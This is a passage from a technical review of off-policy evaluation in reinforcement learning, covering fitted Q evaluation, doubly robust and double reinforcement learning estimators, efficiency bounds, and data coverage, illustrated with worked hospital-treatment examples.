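and regresses it on $s_t$ and $a_t$ to get $\hat q_t$. The same step is repeated back to the first decision, with $\hat v_{t+1}$ multiplied by $\gamma$ if later rewards count for less. The final estimate is the average over the recorded starting states:

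$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat v_1\big(s_1^{(i)}\big)$$

In the two-day example, the first regression gives 95% for treating a mild patient and 60% for treating a severe one. For day one, the target is therefore 0.95 for the 120 treated patients who improved and 0.60 for the 80 who did not. These targets average 0.81, the same as in the simulation. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the two methods always agree when the model has a separate entry for every state and action.

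The target in fitted Q evaluation uses the recorded next state but not what the clinicians did afterwards. Suppose a patient was treated on day one but not on day two. When evaluating a policy that treats on both days, this patient's trajectory gets a weight of zero. Fitted Q evaluation still uses the patient's first day, but replaces the actual outcome with the one predicted if treatment had continued on day two.

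If the process has no fixed end, the analyst repeats the regression, each time building the targets from the last fitted $\hat q$, until the predictions stop changing, which does not always happen.

### What the regressions require

Realisability means that the family of models contains the target policy's true Q function. Bellman completeness is stronger. Take any function $f$ in the family, whether or not it is anywhere near the truth, and use it to build regression targets. The exact average of those targets, for each state and action, must also be in the family:

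$$(\mathcal{T} f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, f(s',a') \;\Big|\; s,a \Big]$$

A table with one entry per state and action satisfies both conditions because it can represent any function. With other families, adding functions can only help realisability, but it can break completeness because each new function adds targets that the family must also match.

A toy example with unlimited data shows what can go wrong without completeness. State A always leads to state B, B always leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so the true value of both states is zero. The model predicts $\theta$ in A and $2\theta$ in B, which is exactly right when $\theta = 0$. If $\theta$ starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the regression target is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 in both states. No single $\theta$ gives 1.9 in both, and if 90% of the records come from A, the best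 fit is $\theta \approx 1.61$. Each further round multiplies $\theta$ by about 1.61, so after ten rounds the predicted value of A is about 115.

The trouble arises because a policy that starts in A spends 95% of its discounted time in B, but the regression mostly fits A, where most of the records are. With records in the policy's own proportions, $\theta$ would shrink by about 4% a round and approach zero. Van der Laan and Kallus note that, in general, the backward step is stable when errors are measured where the target policy goes, but the regression minimises errors where the logged data are. One of their remedies weights each regression by the occupancy ratio that FORE estimates. Their error bounds for this version do not require Bellman completeness.

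Even when the regressions are stable, their errors add up. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, use an identity that makes this exact. For any fitted $\hat q$, good or bad, and apart from chance variation in the starting states,

$$\hat V - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big( \hat q_t(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \hat v_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \Big) \right]$$

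with $\hat v_{H+1} = 0$. Each term in the sum is the amount by which the prediction at one step exceeds the reward plus the prediction at the next step. The later predictions cancel in pairs, which leaves the first prediction minus the actual rewards. If every step is too optimistic by one percentage point, a 20-decision evaluation is 20 points too high.

The same formula applies to simulation, because a dynamics model implies a Q function. In the two-day example, a model that estimates a 70% chance of improving on day one, when the true chance is 60%, gives a value of 84.5% instead of 81%. With more days, there are more such errors to add, and they may partly cancel but need not. The formula also averages over the states that the target policy would reach, and the log may have few records of those states to fit the model to.

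### Why the value function from training is not an evaluation

Many algorithms that learn a policy from logged data also produce a value function, and it is tempting to report its average as the policy's expected performance. However, these algorithms usually choose the action with the highest predicted value, and their regression target is

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a} \hat q_{t+1}(s_{t+1}, a)$$

Taking the maximum favours actions whose value the model has overestimated. Suppose that in some state, all 25 dose combinations in the sepsis study would give 80% survival, and that the file has 25 patients for each combination. Some groups will do better than others by chance, and the best group will have a survival rate of about 94% on average. The algorithm will therefore recommend that dose and value it at about 94%. The target for the previous decision then includes the extra 14 points, and taking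 the maximum there may add more.

Running fitted Q evaluation on the same records doesn't solve this. It uses the value of the chosen policy's action instead of the maximum, but the records for that action still show 94%, while a fresh set of patients would give 80% on average. This is why Jiang and Li require the evaluation records to be independent of the policy.

Using a fresh sample does not remove assumptions that the learning and evaluation models share. If the learning algorithm's state omits something important, an evaluation that uses the same state will too. Jiang and Li accept that learning a policy often requires strong assumptions, but argue that an evaluation should not take them as known, since each one makes the estimate less credible. They regard estimates from regression alone as untrustworthy for this reason.

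### Correcting a model with weights

A doubly robust estimator starts with an outcome model and uses importance weights to correct its errors. According to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008), survey statisticians have known about such estimators since the late 1970s.

For one decision, the derivation begins with the direct estimate, which is the average of $\hat v(s)$. Its error is the average gap between predicted and true outcomes under the target policy. Nobody can observe that gap for every patient, but it is visible wherever the clinicians chose an action the target policy might also choose, as the residual $r - \hat q(s,a)$. Importance weighting turns an average over the clinicians' choices into an average over the target policy's, so the weighted residuals estimate the correction:

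$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \hat v(s_i) + w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big) \Big]$$

The doubly robust estimator is correct on average if either the weights or the model is right. If the weights are right, the clinicians' probabilities cancel, so the average of $w\,\hat q(s,a)$ under the clinicians' policy equals the average of $\hat v(s)$. The two model terms then offset each other on average, leaving the ordinary importance sampling estimate. If the model is right, the residuals average zero for every state and action, and multiplying them by a wrong weight doesn't change that.

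With a fitted weight $\hat w$ and a fitted model $\hat q$, write $w$ and $q$ for the true ones. The bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\, (\hat w - w)\,(q - \hat q)\, \big]$$

so it vanishes if either factor is zero.

The target policy in the worked example again treats everyone. The crude model predicts 67% survival for every treated patient. The wrong treatment probability is one half for everybody, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2.

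| Outcome model | Treatment probability | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | Correct | 67% | +10.5 points | 77.5% |
| Correct | Wrong | 77.5% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Correct | Correct | 77.5% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Crude | Wrong | 67% | 0 | 67% |

In the first row, the crude model predicts 67 survivors among the 100 treated mild patients, and 95 survived. It predicts 268 among the 400 treated severe patients, and 240 survived. The residuals sum to +28 for the mild patients and −28 for the severe ones. Multiplying them by the correct weights of 5 and 1.25 gives +140 and −35, which total 105 survivors per 1,000 patients, or 10.5 percentage points.

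In the last row, both groups have a weight of 2 and their residuals cancel, so the correction is zero. A perfect model would also give a correction of zero, so a small correction is not evidence that the model is good.

Combining the two parts can also reduce variance. In the file where the clinicians happened to treat 120 mild patients instead of 100, ordinary importance sampling with the true probabilities gave 87%. The doubly robust estimate is 77.5% with the correct model and 80.3% with the crude one. The crude model helps because the weights of 5 multiply the differences between the outcomes and its prediction of 67%, which are smaller than the outcomes.

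### The recursive form for many decisions

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences of decisions by treating each step as a one-decision problem. At step $t$, the "reward" is the actual reward plus the estimated value of everything that follows. Writing $\rho_t = \pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the ratio at that step, per-decision importance sampling computes $D_t = \rho_t\,(r_t + D_{t+1})$, working backwards from $D_{H+1} = 0$. The doubly robust version adds the model and subtracts it again:

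$$D_t = \hat v_t(s_t) + \rho_t \Big( r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat q_t(s_t, a_t) \Big)$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all trajectories. Multiplying out the recursion gives

$$D_1 = \hat v_1(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{1:t} \Big( r_t + \hat v_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \hat q_t(s_t,a_t) \Big)$$

The terms in brackets are the one-step errors from the identity above, with the sign reversed. The estimator measures the model's error at each logged step, reweights it to match the target policy, and removes it.

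One patient in the two-day example got treatment on day one, improved, and went untreated on day two. The second ratio is zero, so $D_2$ is the model's prediction of 0.95. The clinicians treated half the patients on day one, so the first ratio is 2, and $D_1 = 0.81 + 2 \times (0.95 - 0.81) = 1.09$. A patient who got treatment, stayed severe and then went untreated has $D_1 = 0.81 + 2 \times (0.60 - 0.81) = 0.39$. Importance sampling would give both patients a value of zero.

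The records that supply the corrections must be independent of both the policy and $\hat q$, though Jiang and Li point out that the policy and $\hat q$ may come from the same training data. If no separate records are available for fitting $\hat q$, an analyst can split the evaluation data into parts, use each part to correct a model fitted to the rest, and average the results.

They tested the estimator as a safeguard on Mountain Car, a simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. The program adopted the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence bound, or kept the existing random policy if no bound was better. It adopted better policies with doubly robust bounds than with importance sampling bounds, which were so wide that it rejected anything very different from random driving. When deliberately given bad candidates, the doubly robust version was about as safe as the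 importance sampling version by the time it had 5,000 trajectories.

Long horizons remain a problem even with a good model. In the earlier ten-decision example, only about ten of the 10,000 trajectories had any weight, and each of those had a weight of 1,024. Suppose every patient has an 80% chance of survival, with the outcome determined only after the last decision, and the model predicts this probability correctly. The model alone would then give exactly 80%. The doubly robust estimate adds a correction that multiplies the difference between each matching patient's outcome and the model's prediction by 1,024. Its standard error is therefore still about 13 points, compared with 29 for ordinary importance sampling.

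Jiang and Li proved that part of this variance is unavoidable. If the evaluator assumes nothing about which histories are equivalent, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q function.

### The weighted and blended variants

The weighted doubly robust estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) reduces variance but introduces some bias, which disappears as data accumulate. It divides the weights at each step by their sum over all trajectories, as weighted importance sampling does. In the file with 120 treated mild patients and the crude model, this lowers the estimate from 80.3% to 79.1%.

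In their simulations, the weighted doubly robust estimator always had a lower mean squared error than the other estimators that used a full set of importance weights, but it did not always beat the outcome model. In one task, ModelFail, the model could not represent the true process, so its error stopped falling even as more data was added, while the weighted doubly robust estimator's error kept shrinking. In another, ModelWin, the model quickly became accurate and was the better choice, because randomness in the logged data left residuals that large weights magnified in the doubly robust estimate.

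MAGIC, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining", is their attempt to get the better of the two without knowing in advance which it is. It computes several estimates of the same value. One uses the model alone, one is the full weighted doubly robust estimate, and the others use weighted corrections up to some step and the model's predictions after it. Correcting more steps reduces bias and raises variance. MAGIC averages these estimates, choosing non-negative shares $x_j$ that add up to 1 and minimise an estimate of the mean squared error:

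$$\min_x \; x^{\top}\big(\hat\Omega + \hat b\, \hat b^{\top}\big)\, x$$

Here $\hat\Omega$ contains the estimated variances and covariances, and $\hat b$ the estimated biases. The biases are hard to estimate because measuring them exactly would require the true value. Thomas and Brunskill take a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate and use each estimate's distance from that interval as its estimated bias. Suppose the model predicts 80% and the interval runs from 55% to 85%. The model's estimated bias is then zero, and it gets a large share because its variance is low. If more data narrow the interval to between 68% and 72%, the estimated bias rises to 8 points and the share falls.

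MAGIC generally matched or beat the better of the two estimators it combines, although it did slightly worse than the model on ModelWin. It had the lowest error on a task where the state was incomplete early on and complete later. A simpler version that could blend only the two extremes did relatively poorly there, because the best approach was to use weights for the early steps and the model for the rest.

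MAGIC is designed for accuracy on average. With few records, it relies mostly on the model, which is also when errors in the model are hardest to detect from the records. A hospital that has to show a policy is safe therefore can't treat agreement between MAGIC and the model as independent support.

### The efficiency bound and double reinforcement learning

An efficiency bound is a limit on how accurate estimators can be in large samples, given what the evaluator is willing to assume. For one decision, Uehara and colleagues give it as

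$$n \times \text{mean squared error} \;\ge\; \operatorname{Var}\big(v(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\, w^2\, \operatorname{Var}(R \mid s,a)\, \big]$$

The first term reflects which patients happen to be in the file, and the second reflects chance in their outcomes, magnified by the weights. The inequality holds for large $n$ and for "regular" estimators, a class that excludes those that do well only in a few special cases.

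In the worked example, the bound for a policy of treating everyone corresponds to a standard error of 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 patients. Ordinary importance sampling with the true probabilities has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the weighted form has a standard error of 1.9 points. A doubly robust estimator reaches the bound if its outcome model and treatment probabilities are both estimated well. Ordinary importance sampling would need about seven times as many patients to achieve the same precision.

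For sequences, Kallus and Uehara showed that the bound depends heavily on whether the state is complete. If the state is incomplete, each step's term contains the square of the trajectory weight $w_{1:t}$, and the bound generally grows exponentially with the horizon. If the state is complete, the state-action ratio from the previous section, $\mu_t = d_t^{\pi_e}/d_t^{\pi_b}$, replaces the trajectory weight. The bound then grows no faster than the square of the horizon, provided that the ratios and rewards stay within fixed limits. In the circle-of-states example, the average square after ten steps is over 130,000 for the trajectory weight and 3.25 for the state-action ratio. Knowing the behaviour policy doesn't change either bound.

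Double reinforcement learning is their estimator for reaching the lower bound. It has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the new ratio in place of the trajectory weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{DRL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\, \hat v_1(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat\mu_t(s_t,a_t) \Big( r_t + \hat v_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \hat q_t(s_t,a_t) \Big) \right]$$

The analyst divides the trajectories into groups, fits $\hat q$ and $\hat\mu$ on all but one group, applies the formula to the group left out, and repeats this for each of the others. This cross-fitting prevents the models from fitting the noise in the records to which the formula is applied.

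The estimate is consistent if either $\hat q$ or $\hat\mu$ is. It reaches the bound if both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because their product then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which ordinary sampling error falls. At a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times at $n^{-1/2}$. Slow but flexible methods such as random forests can therefore be used, as long as their errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

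Kallus and Uehara tested this on a simulated process with about 30 decisions, a known behaviour policy, and a very different target policy. The table gives the root mean squared errors with 1,500 trajectories.

| Estimator | Both models correct | Outcome model wrong | Ratio model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Outcome model alone | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.70 |
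| Doubly robust, trajectory weights | 36.1 | 77.6 | 36.1 |
| Double reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 10.3 | 0.73 |

The estimators with trajectory weights did badly throughout, and their measured errors are uncertain because a few enormous weights dominate them. When given the wrong outcome model, the standard doubly robust estimator was still consistent because its weights were exact, but its error was nearly twice that of importance sampling. Double reinforcement learning was hardly better than the wrong outcome model at this sample size, but with 4,500 trajectories its error fell to 5.5, while the outcome model's stayed at 10.8.

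When there are few possible states and actions, a simple table of estimated Q values also reaches the bound, so a more complex estimator has no advantage in large samples.

The bound is even lower for a process whose rules stay the same over time. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) derives this bound for data that may contain only a few long trajectories, and gives an estimator that attains it. Many earlier estimators don't fully use the fact that the rules stay the same, so their errors shrink at a slower rate.

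### When both parts are wrong

An analyst rarely has an exact model of either outcomes or clinicians' decisions. Small errors in both models don't guarantee a small bias, even though the bias formula multiplies them together, because a small error in a probability can produce a large error in a weight. If clinicians treat some kind of patient 1% of the time and the model estimates 0.1%, the weight is 1,000 instead of 100, and it multiplies the outcome model's error for those patients.

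Kang and Schafer tested this in a simulation where the task was to estimate a population average, with a true value of 210, when about half the outcomes were missing. This is equivalent to a one-decision evaluation in which about half the patients did not get the treatment. The analyst saw distorted versions of the variables that determined both the outcomes and whether they were missing. The resulting models were wrong but looked good. In a typical sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, the usual checks showed no problems, and the fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct model.

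With both models correct, the standard doubly robust estimator had a root mean squared error of 2.48 in samples of 200 and 1.17 in samples of 1,000. With both slightly wrong, the errors were 12.96 and 157.21. The error grew with sample size presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with a tiny fitted probability and thus an enormous weight. In samples of 1,000, the median error, which a few extreme samples can't dominate, also rose from 0.79 with correct models to 5.32 with slightly wrong ones. The estimator did worse than either weighting or regression alone.

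Other ways of combining the same two models were much less erratic. Using the weights to fit the outcome regression, instead of to correct it afterwards, gave an error of 3.33 with 1,000 observations. Adding the fitted probability to the regression as five broad categories gave an error of 2.10, the lowest of any doubly robust method tested with both models wrong, but still higher than the error from plain regression.

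*Rejoinder* (2008), the simulation designers' reply to critics, explains that it took considerable trial and error to find a case with the features they wanted, such as a good but imperfect fit and plausible overlap between the groups. They took those features from a real study of dieting among high-school students, so the case is not far-fetched. But a single case found this way can't show how often such failures occur.

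Later work has reduced the danger but not removed it. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a wrong Q function can make the standard doubly robust estimator worse than both ordinary and weighted importance sampling. They propose estimators that are at least as efficient as all three in large samples and, like weighted importance sampling, stay within bounds. Uehara and colleagues list several other estimators that limit the damage from a wrong outcome model, though most need a correct model of the behaviour policy. They also mention one designed to reduce bias when both models are wrong.

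None of these methods helps if the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct, but both models use the same recorded variables. Suppose the hospital in the worked example had never recorded severity. The best outcome model would then predict 67% for every treated patient, and the best estimate of the treatment probability would be one half. Both would fit the recorded data perfectly, and the estimator would give the 67% in the last row of the table. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 71%, well below the true value of 77.5%. Adding patients would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

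## Limited coverage

In the worked example, recording severity gives the right answer only because the clinicians treated some patients of each kind. Suppose they had never treated a mild patient. If 450 of the 500 mild patients survive untreated and the outcomes for severe patients stay the same, the clinicians' policy has a value of 73%. The value of treating everyone depends on how mild patients respond to the treatment, which nobody has observed.

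| Survival of mild patients if treated | Recorded survivors: mild untreated, severe treated, severe untreated | Value of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 of 500, 240 of 400, 40 of 100 | 30% |
| 95% | 450 of 500, 240 of 400, 40 of 100 | 77.5% |
| 100% | 450 of 500, 240 of 400, 40 of 100 | 80% |

The records are identical in every row, so no calculation on them can tell the rows apart. Statisticians say that the policy's value is not identified. Since a survival rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, the records show only that the value lies between 30% and 80%, a range that includes the clinicians' 73%.

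The width of the range is the span of possible rewards multiplied by how often the target policy takes an unrecorded action. A policy that treated every severe patient but only one mild patient in ten would have a value between 70.5% and 75.5%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow either range. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves this in general. Narrowing the ranges requires either an assumption that links the unrecorded action to recorded ones or new data in which somebody takes the action.

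### Three measures of coverage

The strictest measure of coverage requires that every whole trajectory that can occur under the target policy also be possible under the behaviour policy. The larger the importance weights, the closer this condition is to failing.

Methods that join pieces of different patients' stays need less. For them it is enough that each state-action pair occurs in the records, and the usual measure is the concentrability coefficient,

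$$C = \max_{t,\,s,\,a} \; \frac{d_t^{\pi_e}(s,a)}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

In the original example $C$ is 5, because treated mild patients make up half of all patients under the target policy and a tenth of the records. If the clinicians never treat mild patients, $C$ is infinite. If they treat one in 1,000, coverage holds formally and $C$ is 1,000, but a file with 500 mild patients has a 61% chance of containing none who were treated. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* why $C$ determines how much data is needed when there are few states. If the reward in the worst-covered state could be either +1 or −1, an evaluator can't tell which until a record from that state appears, and that takes at least $C$ records on average.

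Learning a policy can require more coverage than evaluating one. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of $C$ that takes the maximum over all policies, so the records must cover every state that any policy could reach. A weaker version requires coverage only of the best policy. Rawat reports a proof that, with this version, the data needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value grow in proportion to $C/\epsilon^2$, the number of states and the square of the horizon. If $C$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy in the worst case. But in the hospital that never treats mild patients, the records are still enough to show that treating every severe patient would raise survival from 73% to 75%.

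Coverage can also be measured relative to a model. For a linear model with features $\phi(s,a)$, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the standard measure as

$$C_{\text{lin}} = \bar\phi_e^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \bar\phi_e$$

where $\bar\phi_e$ is the average feature vector under the target policy and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the records. Take a model in which survival is a baseline plus an effect of severity plus an effect of treatment. For treating everyone in the hospital that never treats mild patients, $C_{\text{lin}}$ is only 5.5, although $C$ is infinite. The model assumes that treatment helps mild patients exactly as much as severe ones, so the treated severe patients supply the missing evidence. The reassuring figure depends entirely on that assumption.

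### How the estimators conceal the gap

All the estimators in the previous sections still produce estimates when coverage fails. The true value of treating everyone in this hospital is 77.5%, and the estimators give the following values.

| Estimator | Handling of the 500 mild patients | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Weight of zero | 30% |
| Weighted importance sampling | Left out of the average | 60% |
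| Linear outcome model | Predicted survival of 110% | 85% |
| Logistic outcome model | Predicted survival of 95.3% | 77.6% |
| Doubly robust, linear model | Predicted survival of 110%, no correction | 85% |

Ordinary importance sampling in effect gives the missing cases a reward of zero, which here means counting them as deaths. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives the bias as minus the reward that the unsupported actions would have earned, so the estimate here is 0.5 × 95%, or 47.5 points, too low. The direction of the error depends on how the analyst scores outcomes. With 0 for survival and −1 for death, the same method would count every mild patient as a survivor and give an estimate of 80%.

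Weighted importance sampling uses the survival rate of treated severe patients as its estimate for all patients. Its effective sample size is 400, compared with 320 when the clinicians treated some mild patients, so this diagnostic looks better when coverage is worse. The problem does show in the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

Both regressions fit all three recorded survival rates exactly. The linear one is obviously wrong, but its 95% confidence interval, about 78% to 92%, looks reasonable. The logistic one is almost right only by luck, because it would predict 95.3% even if the treatment killed every mild patient. The data include no treated mild patients, so the doubly robust estimator has no residuals with which to correct the model for that group. It returns the model's prediction unchanged, even if the treatment probabilities are correct.

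### Why learned policies favour rare actions

A learned policy tends to choose actions that are rare in the logged data, because learning selects the actions that look best, and an action with few records is more likely to look excellent by chance. A policy written in advance may or may not choose such actions.

Suppose a state has five common doses, each with 400 patients and a true survival rate of 80%, and 20 rare doses, each with four patients and a true survival rate of 60%. The rare doses account for less than 4% of the records. The recorded survival rates for the common doses will all be close to 80%. The chance that all four patients survive on any given rare dose is 13%, so about 94% of such datasets will contain at least one rare dose with no recorded deaths. An algorithm that picks the dose with the highest average survival will then choose a rare dose and predict no deaths, although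 its true death rate is 40%, twice that of the common doses.

Evaluating the policy on fresh records removes the optimism, but those records also include only about four patients on that dose. If the action never occurs, the choice depends on extrapolation, and the linear model's estimate of 110% strongly favors treating mild patients. When treatment involves several decisions, the policy also learns to steer patients towards states where these overvalued actions are available.

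### When well-spread data are not enough

If the model is right and the records vary widely in every feature, a regression can safely fill the gaps for a single decision, but it can fail badly over longer horizons. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assumed that the Q function of every policy is exactly linear in $d$ known features, and that the records are spread as evenly over those features as is mathematically possible. Any method still needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records in the worst case, where $H$ is the horizon.

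When $d = 8$, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state at the next step, and the other leads to the next ordinary state of the same kind. In the special state, both actions lead to the special state at the next step. The logged data contain only actions taken in ordinary states, so a policy that starts in the special state never reaches a state that the data cover.

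The special state's features are the sum of the four ordinary states' features divided by 2. If each ordinary state is worth $v$, linearity makes the special state worth $4v/2 = 2v$. One step earlier, an ordinary state that leads to it is also worth $2v$, which makes the special state there worth $4v$. The value doubles with each step, so over ten steps it grows to 1,024 times the average reward in the last ordinary states. That reward is +1 or −1 and averages either 0 or 1/1,024, so the policy is worth either 0 or 1. To tell which, the evaluator has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.05% of the time. This takes on the order of a million records for ten steps and a trillion for 20.

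Wang and colleagues give two conditions that remove the problem. The first is that the target policy's next states and actions have features close to those of the recorded ones. Their error bound multiplies together one mismatch factor per step, so over 20 steps the product is about 7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2. The second condition is Bellman completeness, together with the spread of features they already assumed.

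In this construction, concentrability is infinite because the special states are missing from the records. But Foster and colleagues proved that bounding concentrability is not enough for learning a good policy. In their hard cases, the concentrability coefficient over all policies is at most 16, and every policy's Q function is one of two candidate functions. The number of records needed still grows with the cube root of the number of states, so $10^{30}$ states require on the order of $10^{10}$ records. Learning is hard in these cases because the data include records of states that no policy can reach, which create spurious correlations with the states that matter. Foster and colleagues add that the result extends to evaluation.

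Hospital records are complete trajectories from one behaviour policy, so every state in them is reachable. Jia and colleagues showed that evaluation can still require a number of such trajectories that is exponential in the number of steps, $H$, even when concentrability is of order $H^3$ and there are only two candidate Q functions. When there are very many states, hardly any appear twice in the data, so an evaluator can only pool the states that the candidate functions treat alike. In their example, the target policy leaves one such pool by the third step, but in the pooled data it appears to stay there with a probability of at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ at each step, which is 86% when $H = 20$. The share of the behaviour policy's trajectories in that pool roughly halves at each step, so the evaluation comes to depend on a pool with almost no records.

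Bellman completeness removes this obstacle too, as does a correct family of models for the dynamics or for the density ratio. So does a stronger form of concentrability that also limits how concentrated the transitions can be. For policy learning, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) proves that complete trajectories and bounded concentrability are enough if every policy's Q function is linear in known features. The amount of data needed is then polynomial in the horizon, the number of features and the concentrability coefficient.

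Amortila and colleagues offer a more usable condition for linear evaluation with LSTDQ, an algorithm that solves for the model's coefficients directly instead of by repeated regression. In the earlier two-state example, where repeated regression diverged, LSTDQ returns the correct value of zero. Its error depends on "feature-dynamics coverage", which measures how well the records cover the features that would follow if the best linear prediction of the next features replaced the real process. An analyst can estimate this number from the records, but the guarantee still assumes that the target policy's Q function is linear.

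All these lower bounds come from cases designed to be hard, and a particular hospital's data may be much easier to work with. Still, the bounds show that good features and well-spread records aren't enough by themselves to justify trusting an estimate.

### Checking overlap and restricting the policy

Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and, if it is poor, reporting intervals and holding back the policy until more data arrive. The proposed coverage measures include density ratios and ridge leverage scores. A leverage score is essentially $C_{\text{lin}}$ for a single state and action, so it can look acceptable even where the linear model is extrapolating, as the value of 5.5 did above.

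Analysts who find a gap in coverage often trim the cases that lack overlap. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluation without full overlap, warns that trimming and truncation typically change the population under study. Dropping the mild patients gives an estimate of 60% for treating everyone, which is correct only for severe patients.

Restricting the policy is safer than restricting the population. The hospital can evaluate a policy that treats every severe patient and leaves mild patients untreated, as the clinicians do. The logged data identify this policy's value, 75%, for all 1,000 patients. That is 2.5 points lower than if mild patients were treated too. The analyst also has to decide how many records an action needs to count as "supported", and a low threshold would again include the four-patient doses.

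### Pessimistic estimates

A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each action's estimated value before comparing them. The allowance is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records for that action. If it equals $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the dose example, a rare dose with a perfect record scores 100% − 50% = 50% and the best common dose scores about 82% − 5% = 77%, so the learner chooses the common dose. Pessimism also lets a learner manage with records that cover the best policy instead of every policy, because the learner avoids the badly covered ones.

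When pessimism is used to evaluate a given policy, a low score can mean either that the policy is poor or that the logs contain too little data about it. The pessimistic value of treating everyone is 30%, so the hospital would reject that policy even though it would save 45 more patients per 1,000 than the hospital's clinicians do.

### Reporting bounds

An evaluator can report the range of values that the records allow, rather than a single pessimistic figure, and then see which assumptions narrow it. In the hospital example, if doctors agree that treated mild patients would survive at least as often as treated severe ones, the range for treating everyone shrinks from 30–80% to 60–80%. If they also agree that the treatment does not harm mild patients, the range becomes 75–80%, which is above the clinicians' 73%. The decision then depends on whether the treatment harms mild patients, which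 is a medical question that doctors can debate.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) derive such bounds for single decisions in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They estimate the covered part of the value in the usual way and bound the rest by assuming that the average outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two people's recorded characteristics. An uncovered person's average outcome can then differ from the estimate for any covered person by at most $L$ times the distance between the two people.

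They tested this on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They discarded records to simulate a behaviour policy that withheld some articles from users who seemed unlikely to click, and then evaluated policies that withheld them from fewer users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap. A regression alone overestimated the click rates. With $L = 1$, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than bounds that assume only that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

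The choice of $L$ is the weak point. Khan and colleagues suggest asking how large $L$ could be before the decision changes. For example, one policy was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as $L$ was at most 0.5. The records can show that a value of $L$ is too small where there is overlap, but they can't confirm that a value is right where there is no overlap. In a second test, on biological data, $L = 2$ looked acceptable with 5,000 records, but with 10,000 it conflicted with the fitted model in about 90% of samples. The bounds also don't account for random variation in the data. With 1,000 records, even the bounds that assumed nothing about smoothness contained the true value, within a tolerance of 0.01, only 75% of the time.

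### Asking experts about actions nobody took

Tang and Wiens propose filling gaps in the logged data by asking clinicians to review a patient's record and estimate what would have happened under a different treatment.

Adding these annotations to the file as extra patients distorts the estimate. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common and the file has one of each. The first kind has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0 whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5. If a clinician annotates the first patient and the analyst adds the annotation as a new record, the first kind appears twice as often as the second, and importance sampling gives 2/3. Tang and Wiens instead split each patient's weight of 1 between the recorded action and the annotated ones, which leaves the mix of patients unchanged.

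The method was tested on a sepsis simulator with 50 data sets of 1,000 episodes each. The table shows the average root mean squared error and the rank correlation between estimated and true policy values.

| Annotations | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect, added as extra records | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Perfect, with split weights | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Outcomes under usual care, with split weights | 0.070 | 0.96 |
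| The same, corrected with a fitted model | 0.028 | 0.98 |

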